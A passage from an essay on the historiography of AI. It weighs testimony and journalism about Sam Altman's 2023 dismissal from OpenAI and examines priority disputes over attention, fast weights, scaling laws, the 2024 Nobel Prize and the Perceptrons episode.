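Companies have also become more guarded about what they publish on their models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the parameter count, the sources of the training text and the training compute. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld all of these, along with the hardware and the training method, citing competition and safety. Since then, anyone dividing the credit for an OpenAI model among compute, data and algorithms has had to estimate figures that the company used to publish.

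## Memoirs, sworn testimony and journalism

Most of what the public knows about the history of frontier AI comes from participants' recollections, either directly or through journalists' books and articles. Recollections can fill gaps that emails leave, such as why a director changed sides or what someone said in a meeting with no minutes. But participants speak with hindsight, they have usually told the story many times, and some own shares in the company they are describing.

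### Who writes the history

In *The Missing Interdiscipline*, Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog surveyed more than 40 historical works on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. They sorted the works into six genres, mainly by each writer's training and by whether the work had a research question and was peer reviewed.

| Genre | Usual authors | Main use | Main weakness |
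|---|---|---|---|
| Popular histories | AI practitioners | Overview of several decades, with anecdotes | Too much about events close to the author |
| Reflections | AI practitioners | Raising topics for debate | Often no peer review |
| Literature surveys | AI practitioners | Tracing who published what | Little depth |
| Analytical historiography | AI practitioners | Finding trends in numbers | Does not explain the trends |
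| Philosophical historiography | Philosophers | Connecting AI with older ideas | Hard for practitioners to follow |
| Socio-political historiography | Historians, sociologists, ethicists | Explaining social effects, with less bias | Little technical content |

Practitioners write four of the six genres, usually without training in historical method. Trained historians and social scientists came to the subject late. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog found only one socio-political work from before 2012, Olazaran's 1996 paper on Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of early neural networks.

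The first of the survey's three obstacles to better work is that practitioners and historians talk to each other so little. Historians of computing have already argued about this divide. In 2007 Martin Campbell-Kelly welcomed his field's move from technical to social topics. The computer scientist Donald Knuth objected that a history without the technical content was of limited use to people like him. Thomas Haigh replied that computer scientists who wanted technical history would have to write it themselves and pay for the posts and journals it needed. The divide weakens causal claims, because few people can both judge whether an algorithm mattered and assess a witness's reliability.

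Another obstacle is confusion about the subject, because some authors write about machine learning and others about AI in general. Aaron Plasek argued in 2016 that the second group tends to overlook the making of large labelled datasets. An author who leaves out datasets rules them out as a cause before weighing the evidence.

The third obstacle is that the events are recent. Companies and governments still keep much of the record secret, and many of the people writing the history took part in it. This led to a quarrel on Connectionists, a mailing list for neural-network researchers, over the histories written by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has long claimed priority for himself and others. One participant called Schmidhuber "part of history, not a historian". Terrence Sejnowski, who had himself published a popular history of deep learning in 2018, suggested that historians would sort it out in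 a hundred years.

Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog argue against waiting to write the history of machine learning, because the field may never stop being contemporary. Historians a century from now may have better archives and will have no financial stake in OpenAI, but they won't be able to interview the people involved. It seems better to let participants write now and to treat what they write as testimony.

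### Three books and their central figures

Three recent books tell overlapping stories but focus on different people. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) is about OpenAI as an institution. Hao, who had profiled the company for MIT Technology Review in 2020, interviewed around 260 people, but OpenAI and Altman declined to take part. She argues that OpenAI chose to pursue ever larger models when other kinds of AI were possible, and that its success led the rest of the industry to follow. She compares the leading firms to colonial empires because they take other people's data, labour and land.

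Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025) is a biography of Altman. Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, conducted more than 250 interviews, including many hours with Altman. She attributes much of what happened to his talent for persuading people and raising money. Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) draws on long interviews with Demis Hassabis and puts him and DeepMind at the centre of the pursuit of superintelligence.

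The three authors could agree on every date and still credit different people, because a biographer chooses a central figure before weighing the causes. Someone who spends three years on Altman's life is unlikely to conclude that another chief executive would have done much the same. Access matters too. When a company refuses to cooperate, the author relies more on former employees, many of whom left because they disagreed with it. When the subject cooperates, readers get his side at length, and the author may hesitate to risk losing his cooperation.

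The best-known correction to any of these books came in 2025, when the writer Andy Masley pointed out that Hao had overstated the water use of a planned Google data centre in Chile, compared with that of a nearby community, by a factor of a thousand or more. The error, which was unrelated to access, seems to have come from confusing litres with cubic metres in an official figure, and Hao acknowledged it. It affects her argument about how large models harm other people, but not her account of why OpenAI built them.

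Anonymous sourcing is harder to check, since readers cannot tell how many people supplied a claim or whether any of them witnessed the events. Musk's lawsuit provided a rare chance to check an article against sworn testimony. In October 2025 lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath about an article on Altman's dismissal that Hagey had published in the Wall Street Journal that March. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial copy posted on the online forum LessWrong, he had never spoken to her and did not know who had. He confirmed the article's statement that he had been waiting for a moment when the make-up of the board would allow Altman's replacement. He denied its statement that he had expected OpenAI's employees to cheer, and said he had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

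Both sentences describe what Sutskever was thinking, and Hagey got both from somewhere else. One was right, and the other was at least exaggerated, unless Sutskever misremembered his own expectations two years later, perhaps because it was more embarrassing to have expected cheers. Either way, he hadn't foreseen the revolt that followed.

### Why the board dismissed Altman

Journalists had written about Altman's dismissal in November 2023 many times before most of the people involved testified about it. The outline is undisputed. Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* that four OpenAI directors (Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) signed a document dismissing Altman on 16 November. The next day the board announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", without giving an example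 (OpenAI, 2023). Within a week Altman had returned and most of those directors had left the board.

Toner has given two accounts of why the board removed Altman. On a podcast in 2024, she said that after years of innocuous-sounding explanations, the four directors could no longer believe what Altman told them (Fortune, 2024). She said the situation became critical when she co-wrote a paper in October 2023 that was kinder to Anthropic's approach to safety than to OpenAI's, and Altman lied to other directors to try to get her off the board. Under oath in 2026, she said there was "no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). She described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and said a starting point was when Sutskever came to her with his own concerns.

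These accounts are compatible, but the podcast version gives more weight to the quarrel over Toner's paper. Sutskever said in his deposition that he thought the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and that he had at one point told Altman he supported her removal. His testimony shows that a director could want Toner gone without having anything to hide, but it doesn't rebut the charge that Altman lied about the dispute.

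McCauley testified that the board had "buckets of concerns", which The Mendocino Voice (2026) lists as resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior executives had brought to the directors. She also said the board was hearing that others at OpenAI had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty. These reports were hearsay, though the directors may well have acted on them.

Murati, the chief technology officer, testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reports that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been honest with her by the autumn of 2023, she answered "Not always". In September 2022, before ChatGPT existed, she had written Altman a memo complaining about "constant panic" and constantly changing priorities. The memo is good evidence that she did not invent her grievances after the event, but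 in the passages made public she complains about bad management and does not accuse him of lying.

Sutskever wrote the most damaging document, a 52-page memo to the independent directors. He opened it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it by a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. She was also the source for the claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, which she had heard from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

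Several witnesses are stronger evidence if their accounts are independent. The Mendocino Voice reports that Musk's lawyer, while cross-examining Altman, named four people who had said under oath that Altman lied to them or misled them: Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. Suppose, for illustration, that each account is three times as likely if the charge is true as if it is false. Four independent accounts would multiply the odds that the charge is true by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81. If the other three were only repeating Murati, the four together would multiply the odds by 3. Starting from even odds, the probability would rise to about 99 per cent in the first case and 75 per cent in the second.

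The truth lies somewhere in between, because each witness also described things they had seen for themselves.

| Claim | Who supports it | How they know |
|---|---|---|
| Altman told colleagues conflicting things | Murati and Sutskever | Their own dealings with him |
| The board had no proper notice of ChatGPT's release | Toner and Zilis | Both were directors at the time |
| The board could not trust what Altman told it | Toner and McCauley | Their own dealings, plus reports from Sutskever and Murati |
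| Altman misreported legal advice about a safety review | Murati | Her conversations with Altman and the lawyer |
| Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Murati, repeated by Sutskever | Something Lightcap told her |
| Altman lied to directors to get Toner removed | Toner | Her account on the podcast |

The claim about ChatGPT has the best support. Toner said the directors learned of the launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media*). Shivon Zilis, then also a director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release without any communication to it (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Zilis has ties to Musk, so her account alone would be weak evidence in his lawsuit, but Toner has no such ties.

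The safety review shows how a story can grow as people repeat it. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, to skip an internal safety board, and that she did not believe this was true. She checked with the lawyer Jason Kwon, found that his account differed from Altman's, and made sure the model went through the board. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended in court that Altman had released the model without a safety review. Sutskever, whose memo discussed the episode, could not say whether the review had taken place or whether Altman had opposed it. He said he had thought he knew at the time, but realized in hindsight that he didn't.

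Altman denied trying to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Two other witnesses supported him. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. This is hardly evidence against Murati's complaint that Altman told different people different things, since he could easily have done that and still been honest with Achiam. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, said that Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest. But Taylor joined the board only after Altman's return, so he had no first-hand knowledge of what Altman had told the earlier directors.

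A witness's interests can make their testimony more or less believable. Sutskever put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, ABC7 News reports, and he thought the company was probably paying for his lawyers. His criticism of Altman is more believable because he made it despite this financial interest in OpenAI's success. Toner and McCauley, by contrast, have an interest in criticising Altman, since they lost their board seats when he returned and need the dismissal to look justified.

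The best-supported explanation for Altman's removal is that the four directors stopped trusting him. This doesn't show that every charge against him was true, since a board can also lose trust because of a false report. Loss of trust alone also doesn't explain why they acted in November 2023. Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, but he considered it impossible until several directors had left and a majority was no longer "obviously friendly" to Altman. Those departures help to explain the timing, though they probably had little to do with Altman's honesty.

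Each of the four directors was also a cause by the but-for test. Altman and Brockman held the other two of the board's six seats, so if a dismissal needed a majority, any one of the four could have prevented it. The board called its review "deliberative", but Sutskever said the process was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

The popular claim that the board dismissed Altman over AI safety is only partly right. Murati called her concerns "completely management related". According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, the decision resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about product safety. The new board had commissioned that investigation, and OpenAI never published it in full. But McCauley connected her doubts about oversight with her belief that the stakes for safety were about to rise. At least some directors probably cared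 so much about a chief executive's candour because of safety, even if no particular danger prompted the vote.

### Why he came back

The directors reinstated Altman within days. No public evidence suggests that they had decided he was honest, but the risk of losing OpenAI's staff had grown. Brockman left on the day of the dismissal, and SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that three senior researchers were also leaving. Satya Nadella offered to hire OpenAI's entire staff at Microsoft, and more than 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to go there unless the board gave in.

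OpenAI's lawyers used the letter at the trial as a sign of confidence in Altman. It is good evidence that the staff wanted him back, but it does little to show that he had been truthful with the board. In the passages that Field quotes, the signatories complain about how the board handled the dismissal and about its decision to replace Murati as interim chief executive. Most of them had never attended a board meeting, and many held equity that would have lost much of its value if the company had collapsed. Murati was the first signatory, and Sutskever also signed, though he had accused Altman of a pattern of lying only weeks before.

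Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive despite her complaints, had pressed the board for a fuller justification, and feared that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. He also said he had not been worried about his equity, which nobody else can check. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". She said Murati had seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her complaints had influenced the board.

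Text messages from that weekend show how quickly the situation changed. In the exchange that ran into the early hours of Monday, 20 November, Murati told Altman that sending the board the staff letter "wouldn't matter", because the directors did not care if everyone quit. Later that morning she told Kevin Scott of Microsoft that the board was close to resigning. When he asked whether it was for real this time, she said she thought so because Sutskever had signed the letter.

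This suggests that Sutskever's change of mind mattered more than another few dozen signatures would have. It wasn't enough alone, because the board held out until later in the week. The letter and Microsoft's offer also strengthened each other. The offer gave the hundreds of people threatening to resign an obvious place to go together, and the letter gave the directors less reason to hope that most of the staff would turn Microsoft down. It is therefore hard to say whether either would have been enough without the other.

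Sutskever testified that over the weekend the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He was very unhappy about the idea, recalled the other directors as much more supportive, and did not know which side had made the approach. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that he couldn't identify. He joined the call with Anthropic's leaders, so his account of it is first-hand, but he knew only second-hand how the idea began.

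D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley held out longer than Sutskever, so their reasons for giving way matter most. Molo asked Sutskever why the board had agreed to resign and bring Altman back, but his answer is missing from the transcript on LessWrong.

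## Publication dates and independent discovery

Published papers have an advantage over testimony because their dates do not depend on anyone's memory. A reliable date proves that the authors had the idea by then. AI researchers usually post papers on a public server before a journal accepts them, and the server dates every version, so historians can often identify the day an idea became public.

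A publication date doesn't show how long the researchers had known a method, since a company may keep one to itself for years. Historians also need to check which version of a text they are reading. The *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* by Jürgen Schmidhuber first appeared in December 2022, but the current version dates from December 2025, so the 2022 date doesn't apply to any passage he added later.

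A publication date also doesn't show that anyone read the paper or that it changed what they did. Historians look for evidence of influence in citations, shared authors and reused code, but even citations can mislead. Authors sometimes cite work they found after finishing their own, or fail to cite work they read years before and forgot.

### Multiples and singletons

When several people publish the same idea at about the same time, this may seem to show that none of them mattered much. The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the best-known version of this argument in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). He called independent discoveries of the same thing "multiples", and took them as a sign that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough people are paying attention to the problem.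 He did not claim to have had this idea first. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 multiples in 1922, and Merton found that people had been rediscovering the idea for centuries.

Merton argued that even "singletons", discoveries made only once, belong to the same pattern as multiples. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his 1961 hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", along with his example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose results were unknown after his death until other people found them again. As the historian John Hedley Brooke explains Merton's view, a singleton is a discovery that others would have made if somebody had not made it first, and scientists' anxiety about priority shows that they know rivals are close behind.

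This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a discovery counts in its favour whether one person made it or two. *Final Multiple Discovery* (2026) reports critics' complaint that the theory does not account for singletons. A historian who wants to treat a singleton as a forestalled multiple ought to find the rivals and their abandoned drafts and half-finished experiments.

Merton was more careful about inevitability than many people who cite him. He wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which are "still poorly identified" because the record usually names the people who succeeded and leaves out those who tried and failed. Nobody knows how many competent people must work on a problem before a solution becomes likely. Suppose that each research group has a 20 per cent chance of solving a problem within a year, independently of the others.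 The chance that at least one succeeds is 89 per cent with ten groups and 36 per cent with two. Merton warned that funders who cut "wasteful duplication" might therefore prevent the discovery.

He also rejected the argument that all but one of the discoverers are superfluous. A finding can go unnoticed when it first appears, and a second or third announcement makes it more likely that other scientists will take it up. He thought that other people would eventually have made each of a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken many people to make them all. If he was right, losing a genius could delay a field considerably even if all of the genius's discoveries were multiples.

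Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested Merton's theory on a much larger scale, using 12,564 influential papers. They looked for papers that displaced the most heavily cited work in their own reference lists, so that later authors cited the new paper and ignored the old one. They counted papers that displaced the same predecessor as versions of one discovery.

Merton's model implies that the number of discoverers per finding should follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for rare and independent events. If possible findings had one discoverer on average, about 37 per cent would have none, 37 per cent would have one, 18 per cent would have two and 8 per cent would have more. Li and colleagues found a much longer tail, with far more discoverers for some findings than the model predicts. The same was true of Merton's 264 cases and of a later collection of 1,434. They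 concluded that multiples are not independent of one another, but that the results still support Merton's claim of inevitability.

The first conclusion weakens the second. If two people make a discovery because both have read the same paper, we learn little from their success about what would have happened without that paper. In one of its examples, the study says that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed the structure of DNA in 1953 independently of James Watson and Francis Crick. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data before they published. The method can also miss genuine simultaneous discoveries. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) points out that if one of two simultaneous papers cites the other, the index of displacement can hide the fact that both made the breakthrough.

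The names of discoveries are an even worse guide to who came first. Stigler's law, which the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed in 1980, holds that "no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer". *Stigler’s Law of Eponymy*, an article on the medical education site LITFL, notes that he deliberately made the law an example of itself by crediting it to Merton. Another example is Hubble's law, which Georges Lemaître derived two years before Edwin Hubble, according to *Stigler's law of eponymy*. Stigler's explanation was that working scientists, most of whom are not historians, choose the names. They tend to name an idea after whoever made it known to them, so a name is better evidence of who spread an idea than of who had it first.

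### Who invented attention?

Attention, the mechanism inside the transformer, lets a model that is processing one word score how relevant each word so far is, and turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. Its output is the weighted average of what the model has stored about those words:

output = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₜvₜ

Each v is the information stored for one word, called its value, and each α is that word's weight. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) explains that the model scores each word by comparing its "key" with a "query" for the current word. The softmax function then converts the scores into weights and exaggerates the differences between them. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 become weights of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent, whereas dividing each score by the total would give 50, 33 and 17 per cent.

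Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced this weighted average to machine translation in a paper posted on 1 September 2014. Bahdanau later described how he arrived at the idea in an email to Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who published it in December 2024, about two years after receiving it. Bahdanau was an intern in Bengio's lab in Montreal at the time, and he doubted that a model could fit a whole sentence into one list of numbers. He thought of moving two cursors through the original sentence and its translation, but this was too hard to build in the five weeks he had left. So he let the model learn where to look in the original. He was thinking of translation exercises at school, when his eyes had moved back and forth between the two texts.

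About a month and a half later, Bahdanau's group saw a paper by Alex Graves and others at DeepMind on Neural Turing Machines, which are neural networks with a separate memory. Bahdanau said it had exactly the same idea as his own work but a completely different motivation. He said Memory Networks, by Jason Weston and others at Facebook, had a similar mechanism, and that his work was independent of both. He also thought attention was a nearly obvious idea that somebody else would soon have found.

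The dates support him. Graves's paper appeared on 20 October, seven weeks after Bahdanau's, and it does use a weighted average whose weights depend on content. The resemblance to Memory Networks is looser, because the 2014 version picked the best-scoring memory instead of averaging over all of them. Facebook researchers published an averaging version in 2015.

However, the 2014 inventions of Bahdanau and Graves had a common ancestor in a model that Graves had published in 2013. It produced handwriting while a soft window, which was also a weighted average, slid along the text to be written. The window could only move forwards, whereas Bahdanau's model could draw on any part of the sentence. Bahdanau says in his email only that he may have read Graves's 2013 paper, but his own paper discusses it and explains this difference.

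### The claim for 1991

Schmidhuber puts the origin more than twenty years earlier, and in *Munich 1991* calls his report of 26 March 1991 "the first kind of Transformer". Raschka also takes the connection seriously, and *About LayerNorm Variants in the Original Transformer Paper* includes the work among historical tidbits about language models.

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, set out the mathematical case. If we remove softmax from attention, the weight of each word is just its key multiplied by the query. Since the query q is the same throughout, we can take it outside the sum:

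output = v₁(k₁·q) + … + vₜ(kₜ·q) = (v₁k₁ᵀ + … + vₜkₜᵀ) q

The part in brackets is a fixed-size table of numbers, which the model can update by adding one term, vₜkₜᵀ, for each new word. Schmidhuber's system did essentially the same thing in the early 1990s. One network learned to change the "fast weights" of another, which served as a short-term memory. Anyone can check the algebra, so it hardly matters here that Schmidhuber is an interested party and that Irie has worked with him.

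The best reply to the claim is that softmax is an important part of the invention. Softmax puts the query inside an exponential, so it can't be factored out of the sum. The transformer therefore has to keep a key and a value for every earlier word, and its computation grows with the square of the text's length, whereas the 1991 design's computation grows in proportion to the length. In return, the transformer is much better at picking out one item from a very large memory. Schlag and colleagues themselves show that a fixed-size table can't hold more associations than the keys have dimensions without interference. Irie and Gershman report that the basic version without softmax performs far worse in practice, although later researchers have improved on it.

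Even without softmax, the match is not exact. In the equations that Schlag and colleagues give for the original system, it reads its memory with the raw input rather than a separate learned query. Irie and Gershman credit their basic model to the same early work but include a learned query, which seems to make the old design look a little more like a transformer than it was.

Another problem with giving credit for similar algebra is that Schmidhuber would have to give up his own priority. Irie and Gershman point out that the same rearrangement appears in 1964 work by Aizerman and others, and that other researchers described this kind of memory table long before 1991. Schlag and colleagues have a good answer, which is that the earlier systems followed rules fixed in advance, while the 1991 network learned what to write. But this means judging a system by what it could do, and by that standard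 the 1991 network and the transformer are different inventions.

The *Annotated History* has the same difficulty on a larger scale. It traces the mathematical foundations of neural networks to the chain rule of calculus in 1676 and dates the first neural networks to about 1800, on the grounds that linear regression is mathematically a very simple neural network. Such a history can correct textbooks that start too late, but it doesn't show that later researchers could not have made progress without each of these predecessors.

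There is little evidence that Schmidhuber's work on fast weights influenced the transformer. The 2017 transformer paper cites Bahdanau but none of Schmidhuber's fast-weight papers from the early 1990s. His group has a much stronger claim to influence through the LSTM, a network that he and Sepp Hochreiter published in 1997. In *Five Months in Munich*, akmaier traces the LSTM to a thesis on why deep networks are hard to train, which Hochreiter submitted as Schmidhuber's student in June 1991. The thesis and the 1997 paper share an author, and language researchers used LSTMs very widely until the transformer replaced them.

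Yann LeCun told the New York Times in 2016 that Schmidhuber was obsessed with recognition, which may be true but has no bearing on what happened in 1991. Geoffrey Hinton gave a more relevant reply in 2020, in a dispute over backpropagation (the standard method for working out how to adjust a network's parameters). He said that he had never claimed to have invented it, but that he had shown it could learn interesting internal representations, and that this made it popular. This is a claim about influence, so an earlier date for the method does not refute it.

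Schmidhuber is unusual mainly in how openly he wants credit. Merton found that biographies that describe a scientist as indifferent to priority often recount a priority dispute a few pages later. One biography describes the surgeon William Halsted this way, but about twenty pages later it has him writing that he anticipated a rival's work by five or six years.

### Who first measured scaling laws?

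A scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a model will perform from the amount of data, the number of parameters or the training compute. Many people credit the discovery to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a January 2020 OpenAI paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. Others credit Baidu in 2017 or Bell Labs in 1993. All three groups fitted power laws, in which multiplying an input by ten always reduces the remaining error by the same proportion.

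At Bell Labs, Corinna Cortes and four colleagues wanted to avoid training every candidate network on the whole of a large dataset. In *Learning Curves*, they used the formula

error = a + b/l^α

where l is the number of training examples, a is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and b and α describe how quickly the rest disappears. By fitting the curve to small training runs on handwritten digits, they could predict how well a network would do on the full set.

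In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found power laws in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. A better design usually lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. They also measured how large a model had to be to make good use of a given amount of data.

The OpenAI paper focused on transformers trained on text and treated parameters, data and compute together. Its exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times the compute reduced the loss (the measure of prediction error) by about 11 per cent if developers allocated it well. The paper recommended using most of any additional compute for larger models. DeepMind researchers corrected this advice in 2022, when they found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate.

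| Work | Inputs studied | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Bell Labs, 1993 | Training examples | Choosing between networks without training each one in full |
| Baidu, 2017 | Training examples and model size | Predicting progress in four fields |
| OpenAI, 2020 | Parameters, training text and compute | Dividing a compute budget for a language model |

Bell Labs was therefore the first of the three to publish such a curve fitted to a neural network's error, though theorists had already derived learning curves of this general kind. Baidu has priority over OpenAI for applying power laws to modern language models. OpenAI's strongest claim is to treating all three inputs together and to the rule for dividing a budget, though that rule turned out to be wrong in an important respect.

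Baidu and OpenAI are not a case of multiple discovery. The OpenAI paper calls the Baidu work perhaps the closest to its own. Dario Amodei, one of its authors, had earlier worked at Baidu on a speech recogniser called Deep Speech 2, and the 2015 paper on that system reported that errors fell by about 40 per cent for every tenfold increase in training data. A better candidate is work by Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues, who posted a formula combining model size and data in September 2019. The OpenAI paper, posted four months later, says that its own work was already finished when the formula appeared. Publication dates don't show when the work was finished, but a dated draft or an internal plot could.

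### From a short gap to a short delay

If Graves was seven weeks behind Bahdanau, a reasonable estimate is that attention would have arrived seven weeks later without Bahdanau. This assumes that Graves did not need Bahdanau's paper to finish his own. The two men had read some of the same things, but that doesn't affect the estimate, since Graves would have read them anyway.

The shared background of Graves and Bahdanau matters a great deal for the larger claim that attention was inevitable. Both men worked in a small field with the same kinds of networks and the same graphics chips. Graves had studied under Schmidhuber and worked with Hinton, and Bahdanau's supervisor, Bengio, had been exchanging ideas with Hinton for years. The short gap between their papers is therefore almost no evidence of what would have happened without the chips, or without the few professors who kept working on neural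 networks. Removing Graves would also differ from removing Bahdanau, because it would remove Graves's 2013 handwriting paper as well.

Rivalry can also shorten the gap between publications. Bahdanau told Karpathy that his Montreal group rushed its paper out because it knew that Sutskever and his colleagues at Google were somewhat ahead on neural translation. Without that competition, the group might have taken another month, and the gap would then have been three weeks instead of seven.

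Such an estimate also covers only the step that both people took. Graves and his colleagues used attention to read and write a memory, and tested it on tasks such as copying and sorting. Without Bahdanau, somebody would still have had to try it on translation. The next big step, a model built almost entirely out of attention, came in June 2017. No other group is known to have published the same design at that time. The nearest rival was probably a Facebook translation model from a month earlier, which also avoided processing words strictly one after another but relied on convolutions, a method borrowed from image recognition. It is therefore unclear how much later a transformer would have come without the Google team, or how much the delay would have mattered, which depends on the transformer's measured advantage over the alternatives.

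A delay at one step can cause a longer or shorter delay at the next, or none at all. If the transformer couldn't have been developed before the chips of 2017 were available, a seven-week delay to attention in 2014 wouldn't have changed the transformer's date. But if an early result persuaded someone to start a project that would otherwise never have begun, the effect could be far longer than seven weeks.

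Long gaps are no easier to interpret. Twenty-four years passed between the papers from Bell Labs and Baidu, but Bell Labs didn't necessarily bring scaling laws forward by that much. For much of that time, few people had the data or the computers to use them. Once more people did, Baidu measured scaling laws again, possibly with little help from the Bell Labs work.

### The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics

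Awarding a cash prize implies a claim about what caused an advance, and the prize's rules limit which claims are possible. In October 2024 John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". In 1982 Hopfield described a network that stores patterns and can recover a whole pattern from a damaged version. Hinton helped develop the Boltzmann machine, a related network that uses ideas from statistical physics to learn the regularities in its examples.

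Some physicists complained that this was not physics. Schmidhuber objected on grounds of priority. His *A Nobel Prize for Plagiarism* argues that in 1972, ten years before Hopfield, the Japanese mathematician Shun-ichi Amari published a version of Hopfield's network that could learn. The publication dates support the claim of priority, and Irie and Gershman call these designs "Amari-Little-Hopfield networks", after papers from 1972, 1974 and 1982. But plagiarism means copying, and an earlier date does not show that anyone copied. Hopfield also contributed a quantity he called energy, which falls as the network settles on a stored pattern. This made the network look familiar to physicists and drew many of them into a field that had been out of favour since 1969.

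The rules allow up to three winners, so the committee had room for one more. It could have chosen either Amari, who went on to win the Kyoto Prize in 2025, or Terrence Sejnowski, who invented the Boltzmann machine with Hinton. It could not consider people who had died, such as Alexey Ivakhnenko, whom Schmidhuber credits with the first working deep learning in 1965. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* notes that Nobel Prizes sometimes cause controversy by crediting only a few of many contributors.

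The word "enable" in the Nobel citation is harder to defend than the choice of winners. AlexNet contained neither a Hopfield network nor a Boltzmann machine, and today's standard language models don't either. Around 2006, Hinton and others used a simplified form of the Boltzmann machine to prepare deep networks for training, one layer at a time. This convinced more people that deep networks could work, though researchers later found they could train them without it. In his Nobel lecture, Hinton compared the simplified machine to an enzyme. If he is right, it made deep learning arrive sooner even though it is not part of the finished systems, and its importance depends on how long other researchers would have taken to regain confidence in deep networks without it.

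## Funding, hardware and institutions as causes

Neural networks needed reviving in the 1980s because most American researchers had given up on them in the 1960s. Short histories of AI usually blame Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who criticised the neural networks of the day in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls one remark in the book the greatest misjudgement in the history of modern technology. Such accounts blame individuals in the same way that heroic histories credit them. Other historians emphasise money, machines and institutions instead. Their explanations can also give a single cause, such as a budget, too much credit, even though they sound more rigorous.

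### Did *Perceptrons* end neural network research?

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, developed the perceptron from 1957 with money from the US Navy. His Mark I machine had 400 light sensors, and electric motors turned its knobs to change how much each signal counted. In the simplest case, with two inputs that are each either 0 or 1, a perceptron outputs 1 if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t

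and 0 otherwise. The weights w₁ and w₂ change during training, and t is a threshold. Suppose we want an output of 1 when exactly one input is on. With both inputs off the sum is 0, so t can't be below 0. With one input on, the sum is just that input's weight, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed t, and together they exceed it too. But then the output is also 1 when both inputs are on, which is wrong. No amount of training helps.

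Minsky and Papert proved more general limits of this kind. Researchers already knew in the 1960s that an extra layer of units between input and output solves the two-input problem, but nobody had a good way to train that layer. Minsky and Papert offered no proof about these larger networks, only their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". In the same sentence they called testing that judgement an important research problem, which people who quote the remark tend to leave out.

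Olazaran (1991) examined the episode in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, his doctoral thesis at Edinburgh. He interviewed 42 people, including Minsky, Papert, several of their opponents and two men who had handled research money at the Office of Naval Research. Most of the interviews took place in the United States in the autumn of 1989. He compared people's memories with papers, reviews and reports from the time. Rosenblatt had died in a boating accident in 1971, so Olazaran had to rely on other people's memories of him.

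Three American groups could have answered the book, but two had left the field before it came out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had run into trouble with its machines in the mid-1960s and moved on to antennas and telephone systems, where its learning rule worked well. The other group was at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), where Duda and Nilsson were still asking the Air Force for more money in March 1965. Their request, in *Calculus of Networks of Adaptive Elements* (Duda and Nilsson, 1965), cited four years of achievements. SRI's funding for its neural network machine ran out in 1966, and most of the group switched to robotics and symbolic AI, which builds programs out of explicit rules and symbols.

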